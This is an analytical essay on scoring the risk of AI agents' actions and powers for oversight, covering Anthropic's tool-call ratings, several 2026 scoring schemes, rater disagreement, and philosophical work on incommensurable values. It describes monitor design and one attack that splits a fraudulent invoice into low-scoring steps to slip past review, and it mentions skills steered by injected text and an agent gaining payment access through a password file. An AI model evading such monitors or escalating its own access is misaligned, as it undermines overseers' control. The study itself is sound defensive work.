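A language model that reads an agent's whole request might rate actions better than a formula based partly on the tool's name, since it can consider what the agent is deleting and why. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applied this approach to a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single request by an agent to use a tool, from customers who build on Anthropic's Claude models. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and again for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 meant the action could cause substantial harm. High autonomy meant the agent seemed to be working independently instead of following explicit instructions.

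### A million actions on one scale

The researchers grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each. The table shows some of the clusters they published.

| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys in ordinary-looking software features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
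| Showing patients' medical records to users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Running routine checks on a system's health | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The ranking looks right at the extremes, with stealing keys at the top and routine checks at the bottom. The middle is harder to assess. Showing a medical record changes nothing in the database, yet it got a much higher risk score than irreversible trades that spend money. Claude may have given more weight to privacy than to money, or it may have seen signs that the trades were only practice. Anthropic could not tell whether anyone executed the trades, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests.

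The scores don't mean that showing a medical record is twice as risky as making a trade, because the scale's starting point of 1 is arbitrary. Anthropic treats the scores as comparative. It set no fixed criteria for each level so that Claude could take account of things the researchers hadn't anticipated, but as a result a single score means little by itself.

An average also hides the worst cases in a cluster. If 13 of a hundred trades scored 10 and the rest scored 1, the average would be about 2.2.

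Claude classed 0.8 percent of the calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, as irreversible. The researchers give the example of sending an email to a customer. This share depends on how many small steps agents take. An agent that edits files 499 times and then emails one customer has an irreversible share of 0.2 percent, however important the email is. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where long runs of small edits are common.

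Claude scored each call in its immediate context, but the researchers couldn't link separate calls into a full job. A leak that took one call to read a file and another to send it could therefore look harmless. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading most of the underlying data, so they checked Claude's ratings against internal data where they could. In those checks, Claude sometimes reported that a person was involved when nobody was, so the estimate that 73 percent of calls had some human involvement is probably too high.

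### Sums and maximums

An agent usually has several tools, so a company that wants one score per agent needs a rule for combining the tools' scores. The obvious rule is to add them. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a scoring system for banks' agents that starts with these weights:

| Type of tool | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 |
| Reads data from outside | 1.0 |
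| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 |
| Makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer | 5.0 |

How two agents rank can depend on how their tools' weights are combined. Suppose one agent, the payer, has a single payment tool with a weight of 5.0, and another, the reader, has twelve tools for reading internal data, each with a weight of 0.5. If an agent's score is the sum of its tools' weights, the reader ranks higher, with 6.0 to the payer's 5.0. If the score is the highest weight among its tools, the payer ranks higher, with 5.0 to the reader's 0.5.

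Narayanan and Nagaraj recognise the problem with plain sums. Their example is an agent that indexes a company's logs and documents with 60 read-only tools. Adding its tool weights to its other ratings would place it above an agent that values collateral for loans. They therefore use this formula:

score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × (sum of tool weights, up to 20)

Impact, scored from 1 to 10, rates the most harm a wrong output could cause. Autonomy, scored from 1 to 5, rises as human oversight falls. The highest possible total score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in the top tier, those that score at least 15.2 are in the middle tier, and the rest are in the lowest.

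The next table tries the formula on the payer and the reader, with an autonomy of 3 for both.

| Rule | Payer | Reader | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of tool weights | 5.0 | 6.0 | Reader |
| Highest tool weight | 5.0 | 0.5 | Payer |
| New formula, impact 5 for both | 11.0 | 11.4 | Reader |
| New formula, impact 10 for the payer and 1 for the reader | 20.0 | 4.2 | Payer |

The formula ranks the payment agent first only if someone has already given it a higher impact rating. Under the proposed guidelines, an agent that only looks up information has an impact of 1 and one that can trade without a person's confirmation has 10, so the payment agent would often come first. But impact depends on the largest possible harm, so a manager might rate the payment agent's impact at only 2 because it can't lose more than $5,000. The indexing agent also has an impact of 2. If both had the lowest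 autonomy rating, the payment agent would score 3.2 and the indexing agent 9.2.

The cap on tool weights also has odd effects. Forty read-only tools reach the maximum of 20, as do four wire-transfer tools. In the paper's list of 17 agents, the indexing agent still has the highest tool score, 20, compared with 13 for the trading agent. The trading agent has the higher total only because its impact and autonomy ratings are much higher.

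Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that tools alone can't take an agent out of the lowest tier, because they add at most 8 points. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that having many tools can never lift an agent's tier, which is wrong for agents near a boundary. An agent with an impact of 6, an autonomy of 4 and one read-only tool scores 14.6, in the lowest tier. Five more read-only tools raise its score to 15.6, in the middle tier.

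Scoring an agent by the maximum risk tier of its actions, unlike summing the tiers, gives the same ranking however the tiers are numbered, as long as their order stays the same. But the maximum ignores quantity, so an agent that can make one payment gets the same score as an agent that can make a thousand.

### Steps in a job

*FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety system for financial agents that checks five warning signs before each step, including how powerful the tool is and whether the request contains dangerous settings. Each sign is scored between 0 and 1, and the highest score becomes the tool's risk. The system then takes the higher of this score and the risk of the user's request, so a serious warning counts in full even if everything else about the step looks normal.

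The system adds up the risk scores of the last five steps. If the total is more than 1.0, a stronger and more expensive language model reviews the next action. In the paper's example, an attacker pushes a false invoice through five steps that each score 0.22. No step looks alarming alone, but the total of 1.10 triggers the stronger review.

The sum accounts for persistence, but it also lets five mild steps outrank one dangerous step. An agent whose first step contains a dangerous setting may score only 0.85, which is too low for the stronger review, though a cheaper model still checks the step and can block it. Jia and colleagues set the severity numbers by hand so that they would rise from reading to recommending, writing, and overriding a control. Many other sets of numbers would keep that order, and some would send different jobs to the stronger model.

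*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores how well an agent could undo what it is about to do. A person first lists the ways to reverse each tool's effects. An action with an exact reverse scores close to 1, and an action that can only be partly undone, such as a booking with a cancellation fee, scores less. Irreversible actions and effects on the outside world score 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step gives the whole sequence a 0. In the tests, the system blocked anything that scored below 0.80.

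This rule prevents ten easily reversed steps from making up for one permanent mistake, but it can't rank permanent actions. The office agent's payment, its message and its deletion of a database without a backup would all score 0, and so would a payment of $1. The rule also doesn't account for the number of steps. If each step had an independent 90 percent chance of being reversible, a ten-step job would have only a 35 percent chance of being fully reversible, but its weakest step would still score 0.9.

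Blocking every low-scoring action also had drawbacks. Kang and colleagues tested six models on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Their method improved the average task reward in eight of the 18 model-company combinations. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, but one model's reward on the shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Task reward doesn't measure how much harm the method prevented, and Kang and colleagues note that their score measures recoverability, not safety in general. For example, an agent might make an unauthorised change that is easy to undo.

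### Five ratings in one formula

A single action can also have several features that matter. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, score "skills", which are add-ons that teach an agent to do something new. A language model rates each skill from 0 to 3 on five features, and a formula combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 10:

score = (2 × steerability + 1.5 × data sensitivity + 1.5 × irreversibility + 2 × reach + 2 × chaining) / 2.7

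Steerability is how easily someone's text could change what the skill does. Reach is how many people or systems the harm could affect, and chaining is how much more dangerous the skill is when combined with others. In one of the paper's examples, a skill searches a user's mailbox and deletes matching messages, much as the agent in the Yue case did. Its ratings are 3 for steerability, 2 for data sensitivity, 3 for irreversibility, 1 for reach and 2 for chaining, so it scores 7.2, or "high".

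A weighted sum lets a low rating on one feature offset a high rating on another. For example, one invented skill makes a fixed payment from the user's own account, so it has the maximum rating of 3 for both data sensitivity and irreversibility, and 0 for the rest. Another looks up public information but follows any text it receives, so it has 3 for steerability, 2 for chaining and 0 for the rest. The payment skill scores 3.3 and the look-up skill 3.7. If all five features had equal weight, the payment skill would score 4.0 and the look-up skill 3.3, which would reverse their order and move the payment skill from "low" to "medium".

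Hossain and colleagues call the weights "a design choice" but argue that the ranking hardly depends on them, because malicious skills tend to score high on several features at once. They show that equal weights barely change the scores of two examples, but this is weak evidence about rankings, since small changes in two scores can reverse their order. The argument is more convincing for skills that are bad in every respect than for a useful skill with one dangerous feature, such as the ability to make payments.

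Hossain and colleagues keep their score separate from the older Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Skills that expose data averaged only 1.84 on CVSS, but their average ratings on the five features would give a score of 5.1 on the new scale. The researchers argue that a combined number would hide this difference, which a reviewer can use to tell that the danger is in the skill's instructions and not its code.

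### Twelve classes of action

Another approach is to sort actions into named classes without numbers. Hsu and colleagues, who proposed reliability profiles for banks' agents, list twelve classes.

| Class | Example | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | searching transactions | not applicable |
| 2. Analyse | calculating a score | not applicable |
| 3. Draft for a person | writing a memo | fully reversible |
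| 4. Recommend | suggesting how to settle a case | fully reversible |
| 5. Write internally | adding a case note | reversible |
| 6. Commit internally | closing a case | semi-reversible |
| 7. Communicate externally | notifying a customer | hard to reverse |
| 8. Make a bounded transaction | blocking a card | partially reversible |
| 9. Move funds | releasing a wire transfer | irreversible |
| 10. File with a regulator | reporting suspicious activity | irreversible, with legal effect |
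| 11. Change access or infrastructure | altering permissions | irreversible and increases risk |
| 12. Delegate | creating another agent | increases the agent's powers |

The classes follow reversibility only roughly. A message to a customer is hard to reverse, but it ranks below blocking a card, which is partially reversible. The order therefore also reflects a judgement about consequences. The office agent's payment belongs in class 9 and its messages in class 7, but none of the examples is a deletion. Running code could belong in almost any class, depending on what the code does.

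Hsu and colleagues say that, judged only by the class of its actions, a fully autonomous agent that only reads is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. They add that sensitive data can make the reading agent much riskier. A class describes the type of action but not what the agent acts on, so reading a lunch menu is in the same class as reading a customer's bank statements.

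For this reason, each profile also records six modifiers:

- how sensitive the data is
- whether the agent's actions can be undone without a heavy penalty
- the effect on customers and markets
- whether the agent's tools are fixed in advance or chosen as it works
- who is accountable for the system
- how many people it affects

The profile lists these modifiers alongside the agent's level of autonomy and doesn't combine them into a total. So if one agent moves more money and the other reads more sensitive data, the profile doesn't rank them.

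### Whether raters agree

All these methods require a person or model to assign the ratings. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen) rate 6,108 tools from two collections on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical). They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

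| Collection | Alpha | All three gave the same rating | Ratings differed by two or more levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraTool | 0.523 | 45.7% | 16.6% |
| Seal-Tools | 0.856 | 84.4% | 10.8% |

Raters agreed more on Seal-Tools, where the tool descriptions follow a more standard form. UltraTool is more varied, and its tool descriptions are often general. Some of the disagreement therefore came from the descriptions, and better ones might reduce it.

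The researchers settled the largest disagreements themselves to produce the final ratings. A human expert then rated 150 randomly chosen tools without seeing those ratings. The expert gave the same rating for 60 percent of the tools and came within one level for 77.3 percent. The ratings for the remaining tools, about 34, differed by two levels or more. The weighted kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.362.

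The largest differences were mainly over tools with vaguely described access to personal, financial or health data, which the expert rated as more dangerous than the AI raters did. Hsu and colleagues wanted a modifier for these same cases. With only one expert, we can't tell which ratings were right, but the result shows that AI raters can agree with each other and still disagree with a person. A company that used three models to check each other could still underrate the risk of access to its customers' data.

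The choice of model can matter even more. When Hossain and colleagues had four older AI models judge the same set of skills, the share flagged as vulnerable ranged from 35 to 95 percent. The average risk score was 1.74 with one model and 5.06 with another. Scores for two skills therefore can't be compared unless the same model rated both, and the public ranking of skills records which model produced each score.

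Human raters have similar trouble with CVSS. A person answers set questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs a password, and a formula turns the answers into a score. CVSS guidance says the score shouldn't depend on who does the scoring. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) reports a survey of 196 users, 85 percent of whom found CVSS inconsistent. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68 percent gave different severity ratings to flaws they had already rated. Still, 80 percent of the users in the main survey considered CVSS useful.

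Raters who agree perfectly can still rank risks in the wrong order if the rating levels are too coarse. Many companies use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Suppose a likelihood above 50 percent counts as high, and so does a cost above $5,000. A risk with one high rating is medium, and a risk with none is low. A mistake with a 60 percent chance of costing $1,000 is then a medium risk, and a mistake with a 40 percent chance of costing $4,000 is a low risk, even though the expected loss is $600 for the first and $1,600 for the second.

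Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can do worse than random guessing when more likely harms tend to be less severe. Harms from agents plausibly follow this pattern, since an agent may often send a badly worded email but rarely erase a database.

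### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security flaws, is extending CVSS to agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 2026. The system scores a flaw in a particular agent, so it measures the danger of the flaw more than the agent's power. It starts with the flaw's CVSS score and adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

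score = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (*F* / 10) × *T*] × *M*

*F* is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features such as autonomy, tool access and memory. *T* depends on whether attackers are known to use the flaw and is normally 0.97. *M* is 1 if the company's protections are weak, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

In one of OWASP's examples, malware gives false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's supply. The flaw has a CVSS score of 6.9 and the agent's features add up to 7.5, so with weak protections the result is:

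6.9 + 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 9.2

The ten features have equal weight, like the outcomes in AuthorityLens, so giving an agent long-term memory adds as much to its score as giving it powerful tools.

OWASP warns users not to average the final scores, which are ordinal. It also tells them to ignore differences within a severity band, so a 9.4 and a 9.7 both count as "critical". The advice is sensible, but the formula itself also adds and multiplies ordinal ratings. For example, it adds 0.5 for going from no memory to temporary memory and another 0.5 for going from temporary to permanent memory, but nobody has shown that the two steps add equal danger.

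The formula also pushes scores together near the top. The first eight worked examples have CVSS scores from 5.8 to 9.4, but their final scores run only from 8.9 to 10.0. Seven of the eight are critical, including the water plant and a faked identity used to extort a chief executive. Under OWASP's advice, a company should treat those seven as equally urgent, so the score doesn't help it decide which to fix first.

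The rating for protections has a much larger effect. Replacing weak protections with strong ones lowers the water plant's score from 9.2 to 6.1, a drop of two levels from "critical" to "medium". No flaw can score above 6.7 if the company rates its protections as strong. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their protections work. It is also developing a method based on decision trees to use alongside the scores.

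### Sorting and budgeting

Risk scores are most useful for deciding what a person or a more expensive model should look at first. Nobody could read a million tool calls, but a team could start with the 8,000 that Claude classed as irreversible, or with the clusters that scored above 4. This works as long as the scores put most of the dangerous actions near the top, even if individual scores are imprecise.

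Jia and colleagues tested the finance system against attacks. Without the system, 38.3 percent of attacks succeeded. When scores determined which steps the stronger model reviewed, 15.0 percent succeeded, and the agent approved almost as many legitimate requests as it did without the system. Sending every step to the stronger model reduced successful attacks to 8.4 percent but required 4.7 times as many calls to that model.

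The most serious error is scoring a risky action too low, because reviewers don't look at low-scoring actions. If a model routinely underrates the risk of accessing health records, reviewers will never see the calls that would reveal the mistake. A company can guard against this by also reviewing a random sample of low-scoring actions.

Scores are harder to use for approval thresholds than for sorting, because raters have to agree about cases close to the threshold. One of the filters that Li and colleagues tested is meant to limit an agent to one tool rated 3 or higher. Under their definitions, access to non-sensitive personal data is level 2 and access to sensitive data is level 3. If raters disagree about whether a customer's address is sensitive, they will also disagree about whether a tool that can access it counts towards the limit.

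A risk budget based on adding up these scores would fail even if every rater agreed. With scores like Anthropic's, four routine system health checks at 1.1 each would use as much of the budget as showing one patient's medical records at 4.4. An agent that checked a system every minute would use 1,584 points a day without doing anything dangerous, as much as showing 360 patients' records. Starting the scale at 0 would lower each check's score to almost 0, but it would also change how many checks equal one medical record, and nothing in the ratings determines what that number should be.

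## What is lost when different powers are compared?

Baldwin thought power has no common denominator, and risk scores for agents' actions don't provide one. People might still be able to rank different powers, since they often rank things without a common unit. The question of which agent has more power goes unanswered only if there is no ranking either.

### Having no unit and having no ranking

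Two things are incommensurable if no common unit of value measures both. They are incomparable if no comparison between them is true. Most philosophers assume three possible comparisons (better, worse and equal), so for them two things are incomparable when neither is better and they aren't equal.

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which shaped the modern debate, uses "incommensurable" both for things that cannot be measured in one unit and for things that cannot be compared. Ruth Chang's introduction to *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997) keeps the two ideas apart, and the word's origin shows why. Ancient Greek mathematicians called the side and diagonal of a square incommensurable because the ratio of their lengths cannot be expressed in whole numbers, even though the diagonal is clearly longer. Likewise, the power to delete every customer record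 without a backup is greater than the power to pay one dollar, and we can see this without knowing how many dollars a record is worth. Two things that are incomparable must also be incommensurable, since measuring both in one unit would be a way of comparing them.

A comparison must also be made in some respect. Chang points out in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that a stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but not simply greater. Two managers who disagree about whether deleting or messaging is the greater power may be comparing them in different respects, one by the money at stake and the other by how many outsiders the agent can reach. Below, one power is "greater" than another if more is at stake when the agent misuses it, counting everything the company has reason to care about.

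### The small-improvement argument

Raz's best-known example is a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. They don't seem equal either, because then a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong. Chang later named this the small-improvement argument. Leonard Savage had hinted at a similar argument about preferences in 1954, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*.

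Suppose the office agent's database has a backup. Restoring it would cost about $20,000, but customers would also learn that the company had lost their records for a while. A manager weighs this against the agent's power to make a payment and reasons as follows:

1. Paying up to $5,000 is not a greater power than deleting the database, and deleting the database is not a greater power than paying up to $5,000.
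2. Paying up to $5,001 is a greater power than paying up to $5,000.
3. Paying up to $5,001 is still not a greater power than deleting the database.
4. So the two original powers are not equal, because anything greater than one of two equal powers is greater than the other.

Comparing the sets by inclusion also leaves this pair unranked, but only because inclusion depends solely on what each set contains. The manager has weighed the stakes and still finds neither power greater, so the manager's conclusion is about the powers themselves.

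If the argument is sound, neither power is greater than the other, and they are not equal either. No pair of scores can then describe them correctly, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Rabinowicz makes the same point in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009) about numbers that give only an item's place in an order. The problem therefore affects ordinal scales as well as ratio scales, and approval thresholds as well as budgets.

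### Ignorance, vagueness or a fourth relation

Chang sets out an objection to the first step from Donald Regan, who argues that hard cases are hard because we don't know enough. In his view, one of two careers is better or they are exactly equal, and we should say "I can't tell" rather than "neither is better". Chang replies with the example of a hiring committee that has read everything two philosophers have written and consulted experts around the country. Its members may still conclude that neither candidate is more talented, even though they no longer seem to lack evidence.

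Some comparisons between agents' powers look impossible only because facts are missing, and this is probably more common than in the examples philosophers discuss. Few companies have tested how long a full restore takes, or asked a supplier whether it would return a mistaken payment. Finding out would settle some of these comparisons. This case would still be hard, because the answers wouldn't tell the manager how much customers' trust matters compared with money.

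John Broome attributes such cases to vagueness. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, so counting a man's hairs more carefully doesn't settle a borderline case. "Greater power" may be vague in the same way. Suppose everyone agrees that deleting the database is a greater power than paying up to $2,000, and that paying up to $200,000 is a greater power than deleting it. The phrase can be made exact in many acceptable ways, each with its own cut-off between those sums. The agent's power to pay $5,000 is greater than its power to delete the database if the cut-off is $3,000, but smaller if it is $30,000. On this reading the first step of the argument isn't true, because on every exact meaning the first power is greater than, less than or equal to the second, even though it is indeterminate which power is greater.

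Broome once argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. His main premise was the "collapsing principle". Applied to powers, it implies that if the power to pay is definitely not greater than the power to delete, but it is unsettled whether the power to delete is greater, then the power to delete has the stronger claim and must be greater. A range of definitely incomparable powers would have unsettled cases of this kind at its edges, and the principle rules them out.

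Luke Elson found a counterexample to the principle. Elson likes to take holidays in large countries and otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland definitely isn't large, and France is borderline. So Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and it is unsettled whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, but if France doesn't count as large, it is no better than Ireland. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Broome accepts that the principle fails in such cases, though he thinks it may hold in ordinary ones. Chang finds it plausible only for things that share a unit of measurement, like weights on a balance. The vagueness reading doesn't depend on the principle. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the reading without it, on the ground that vagueness can explain most of what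 is puzzling about these cases.

Chang thinks there is a fourth comparison, in which two things are "on a par". Neither is better and they aren't equal, but they are still comparable. The difference between them has a size but no direction, just as the distance between London and Glasgow is the same in either direction. Chang's *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* describes the case for parity as an argument by elimination, in which ignorance is one of the explanations to rule out.

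To show that such pairs are comparable, Chang imagines Talentlessi, a terrible painter who is clearly less creative than Mozart. If Talentlessi improved little by little until the painter was as good as Michelangelo, no single small improvement could make the painter incomparable with Mozart, so Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too. The same reasoning works for payment limits. Deleting the database is clearly a greater power than paying up to $1, and no extra dollar could make the two incomparable, so they are still comparable when the limit is $5,000. The weakness of this reasoning, which Elson has pressed, is that it also seems to prove that nobody is bald, since losing one hair never makes anyone bald.

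Whether research would help a company score the powers depends on which reading is right. If the manager is ignorant, a correct score exists and research could bring the company closer to it. If "greater" is vague, many scores are acceptable, and a company that publishes one has chosen among them. If the powers are on a par or incomparable, every score is wrong, however much the company learns. On Rabinowicz's account, it is reasonable to prefer either of two things that are on a par, which fits the common case of two sensible managers who know the same facts and disagree. The arguments so far don't settle whether "greater" is vague or the powers are on a par, but in either case no single precise score is uniquely correct.

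### How two harmless swaps can add up

Chang warns against treating incomparable options as interchangeable. In her example, someone who considers tea and coffee incomparable in taste has a cup of hot tea. A friend offers to trade coffee for the tea, and then lukewarm tea for the coffee. Both trades seem reasonable, but the person ends up with worse tea than before.

A series of swaps can leave an agent with greater power than it started with, even if no single swap replaces a power with a greater one. Suppose a company lets administrators replace one of an agent's powers with another as long as the new one isn't greater. An administrator replaces the power to pay up to $5,000 with the power to delete the database. A month later, another administrator replaces that with the power to pay up to $190,000. Neither new power ranks above the one it replaced, so both swaps follow the rule, but the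 agent's payment limit has risen 38-fold.

If the two powers are strictly incomparable, it is hard to say what either administrator did wrong. Broome takes this as a reason to think such comparisons are vague instead. In his version, Sartre's student must choose between looking after his mother in France and joining the Free French in Britain, and he makes two choices that are each acceptable alone but together leave him worse off than he needed to be. Broome argues that, on every exact meaning of "better", one of those choices was a mistake, even if it is indeterminate which.

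The same holds for the swaps. If the cut-off is above $5,000, the first administrator increased the agent's power. Otherwise, the second one did. Chang's idea that people can commit themselves to a value would also help if the company treated its first swap as a decision to count deletion, from then on, as no greater a power than a $5,000 payment. Broome objects that people often choose without committing themselves to anything. A busy administrator clicking "approve" is an example.

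### Arrow's theorem and kinds of power

Judging all the powers together may be asking too much. The company could instead rank its agents separately by each kind of power, then combine the rankings. Bruce Chapman's *Law, incommensurability, and conceptually sequenced argument* (1998) describes a law school committee in a similar position. The committee awards scholarships for financial need, scholarly ability and community service, and no applicant is best on all three.

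These three invented agents pose the same problem:

| Agent | Payment limit | Records it can delete | Outside addresses it can write to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| B | $1,000 | 40,000 | 10 |
| C | $100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

A natural rule is to rank one agent above another if it leads in most of the columns. A then ranks above B because it leads on payments and addresses, and B ranks above C because it leads on payments and records. But C ranks above A because it leads on records and addresses, so the ranking is circular and no agent comes first.

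The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the trouble isn't confined to majority rule. Arrow was writing about voters, but kinds of power can take their place. Suppose there are at least three agents and at least two kinds of power, and each kind supplies a ranking of the agents and no other information. A rule for combining the rankings should meet these conditions:

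- It produces a complete and consistent overall ranking, whatever the separate rankings are.
- If one agent ranks above another on every kind of power, it ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two agents depends only on how each kind of power ranks those two.
- No single kind of power always decides the order by itself.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all the conditions. In outline, the proof starts with a group of kinds of power that settles the order of one pair of agents even when all the other kinds rank the pair the opposite way. The second and third conditions imply that this group can settle the order of every pair, and that any such group with more than one member contains a smaller group that can do the same. Repeating this step leaves a single kind of power that decides every pair, which the last condition forbids.

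People most often give up the third condition. For example, a company could give each agent 2 points for coming first on a kind of power, 1 for second and 0 for third, and add them up. Suppose agent X ranks above agent Y on paying and deleting, and Y ranks above X on messaging and running code. A third agent, Z, comes between them on paying and last on everything else. X beats Y by 6 points to 5. The company then cuts Z's payment limit, so that Z comes last on paying, and lets Z message more addresses, so that it comes between Y and X on messaging. Now Y beats X by 6 to 5, although neither agent has changed. If the top-ranked agent needs a human supervisor, someone could free X from supervision by changing Z's permissions.

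Arrow's conclusion depends on using only rankings, and the table contains amounts. But amounts alone may not be enough to avoid the impossibility. Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that it remains when interval scales replace the rankings, if nothing relates the scales' units to each other. An exchange rate between the units removes it. If a record counts as much as $1 and an address as much as 10 cents, the agents' totals are $5,200 for A, $41,001 for B and $20,100 for C. This ranking is complete and meets all of Arrow's conditions. But if a record and an address each count as 1 cent, A comes first instead of B.

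The company can combine the amounts without an exchange rate by multiplying them, because dollars, records and addresses all have a true zero. Switching from dollars to cents then makes every agent's product 100 times as large and doesn't change their order. C ranks first, with a product of 100 billion, compared with 500 million for A and 400 million for B. But multiplying still imposes a weighting, since doubling any of the three amounts doubles the product. It also gives a score of zero to an agent that can pay any sum but can't delete or send anything.

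So each of the three agents comes first under one of these methods. The theorem shows that separate rankings don't contain the information needed to combine them, not that powers are incomparable. That information has to come from someone's judgement about how much each kind of power matters. A company unwilling to make that judgement can still rank one agent above another if the first ranks higher on every kind of power, but this leaves A, B and C unranked.

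### What one number hides

Even if a company weights the different powers well, reporting only the total hides how much each power contributed to it. Two agents with the same total can have different powers that call for different responses.

A single scale can hide whether an action can be undone. Suppose a mistaken payment would cost a company $200 in staff time before the supplier returned the money, and deleting the company's archive of old photographs would destroy something valued at $200. Both mistakes would be recorded as $200 losses. But if the valuation was wrong, the company couldn't correct the error after deleting the photographs, whereas it would still have time to find out more after a mistaken payment. The company could add $100 to the figure for permanent losses, but then a total of $300 might mean a permanent loss of $200 or a temporary loss of $300.

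A total also leaves out who bears the harm. If an agent overpays a bill by $1,000, the loss falls on the company that chose to use the agent and gains from it. If the agent sends a former customer's new address to someone the customer moved to avoid, and the customer spends $1,000 to move again, the loss falls on a person who never agreed to the risk. A total that counts everyone's losses, as a regulator's might, is $1,000 in both cases. It is also the same whether 40,000 customers lose $1 each or one customer loses $40,000.

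Some wrongs may involve no loss. For example, an agent might tell a client about an illness that an employee had disclosed to the company in confidence, and the client might soon forget it. Nobody is poorer, but the agent broke the employee's confidence. Putting a small price on the disclosure leaves out that breach, which is what the employee would complain about.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) argues in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* that people value things in ways that don't reduce to one larger value, and that no single metric is suitable for assessing them all. People use money, love their friends and respect one another's rights, and these are different ways of valuing rather than different amounts of the same thing. In one of Sunstein's examples, someone who cancels lunch with a friend can't properly offer $20 as compensation. Offering any sum would misrepresent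 what the friend has lost, because it would treat the friendship as a service with a price. Scoring a breach of confidence and an overpayment at 4 points each is the same kind of mistake, even if a manager would worry about both equally.

Raz held that refusing to trade companionship for money is part of what being a companion means. Chang disagrees in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, arguing that people may be indignant at an offer of money for a friendship because they think the friendship is worth vastly more, which is itself a comparison. Chang seems right that this is a comparison, but a person can rank friendship far above money and still think that paying a friend $20 for a missed lunch gets the relationship wrong.

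Finally, a total score can hide an agent's power to gain more power. An agent that reads a settings file on a company server has done no damage, so a score based on direct harm is close to zero. But if the file contains the password for the payment system, the agent can now make payments. Creating a user account or approving a new payee would also score close to zero. Including later harm could raise these scores, but someone would have to predict what the agent would do with each new power and what further powers it could gain. A company that sees only the total can't tell whether it needs to limit the damage from one action or block access to many others.

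Each case has its own remedy. Backups help with permanent losses, and asking customers for consent helps with harm to outsiders. The company may want to forbid the agent from disclosing confidences, and to move it to another machine if it has access to passwords. A manager who knows only that an agent scores 7 can't choose among these remedies.

### Trade-offs that a company makes anyway

Defenders of a common scale have a strong reply. A company has only so many people to check what its agents do, and each hour someone spends reviewing payments is an hour not spent reviewing deletions. Even a manager who thinks the two powers can't be measured in a common unit has to decide how to divide reviewers' time between them, and so trades one off against the other.

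These decisions imply weights that can be calculated. Suppose one team reviews all payments of $500 or more but no deletions of fewer than 1,000 records. If mistakes are equally likely and every review takes the same time, the team is treating the loss of 999 records as no worse than the loss of $500, or at most about 50 cents a record. Another team reviews all deletions of 100 records or more but no payments under $5,000. It is treating the loss of 100 records as at least as bad as the loss of $4,999, or at least about $50 a record. Neither team wrote down a price, so nobody noticed that the two prices differ by a factor of about 100 or more.

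Refusing to state how much records matter relative to money left both less safe than they could have been, because the teams still weighed one against the other and did so inconsistently. Suppose the first team reviewed a deletion of 999 records instead of one $500 payment, and the second reviewed a $4,999 payment instead of a deletion of 100 records. The teams would do as many reviews as before, but would cover $4,499 more in payments and 899 more records.

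People can also challenge an explicit weight. If the company announces that it values a customer record at 50 cents, customers can object, an auditor can ask for the evidence, and a manager can change the figure. Nobody can object to a figure that is only implicit in a rota. In *Incommensurability, welfare economics, and the law*, Richard Craswell (1998) similarly denies that incommensurability undermines economic justifications for legal decisions, and argues that many criticisms of such justifications have little to do with incommensurability.

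The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that doing without a scale avoids the trade-off, but it is weaker as an argument for the scale itself. The improvement in the two teams' reviews didn't depend on an exchange rate between money and records, because the amounts of both under review rose. It required a list of how much of each the teams were covering, and a single total would have hidden those amounts.

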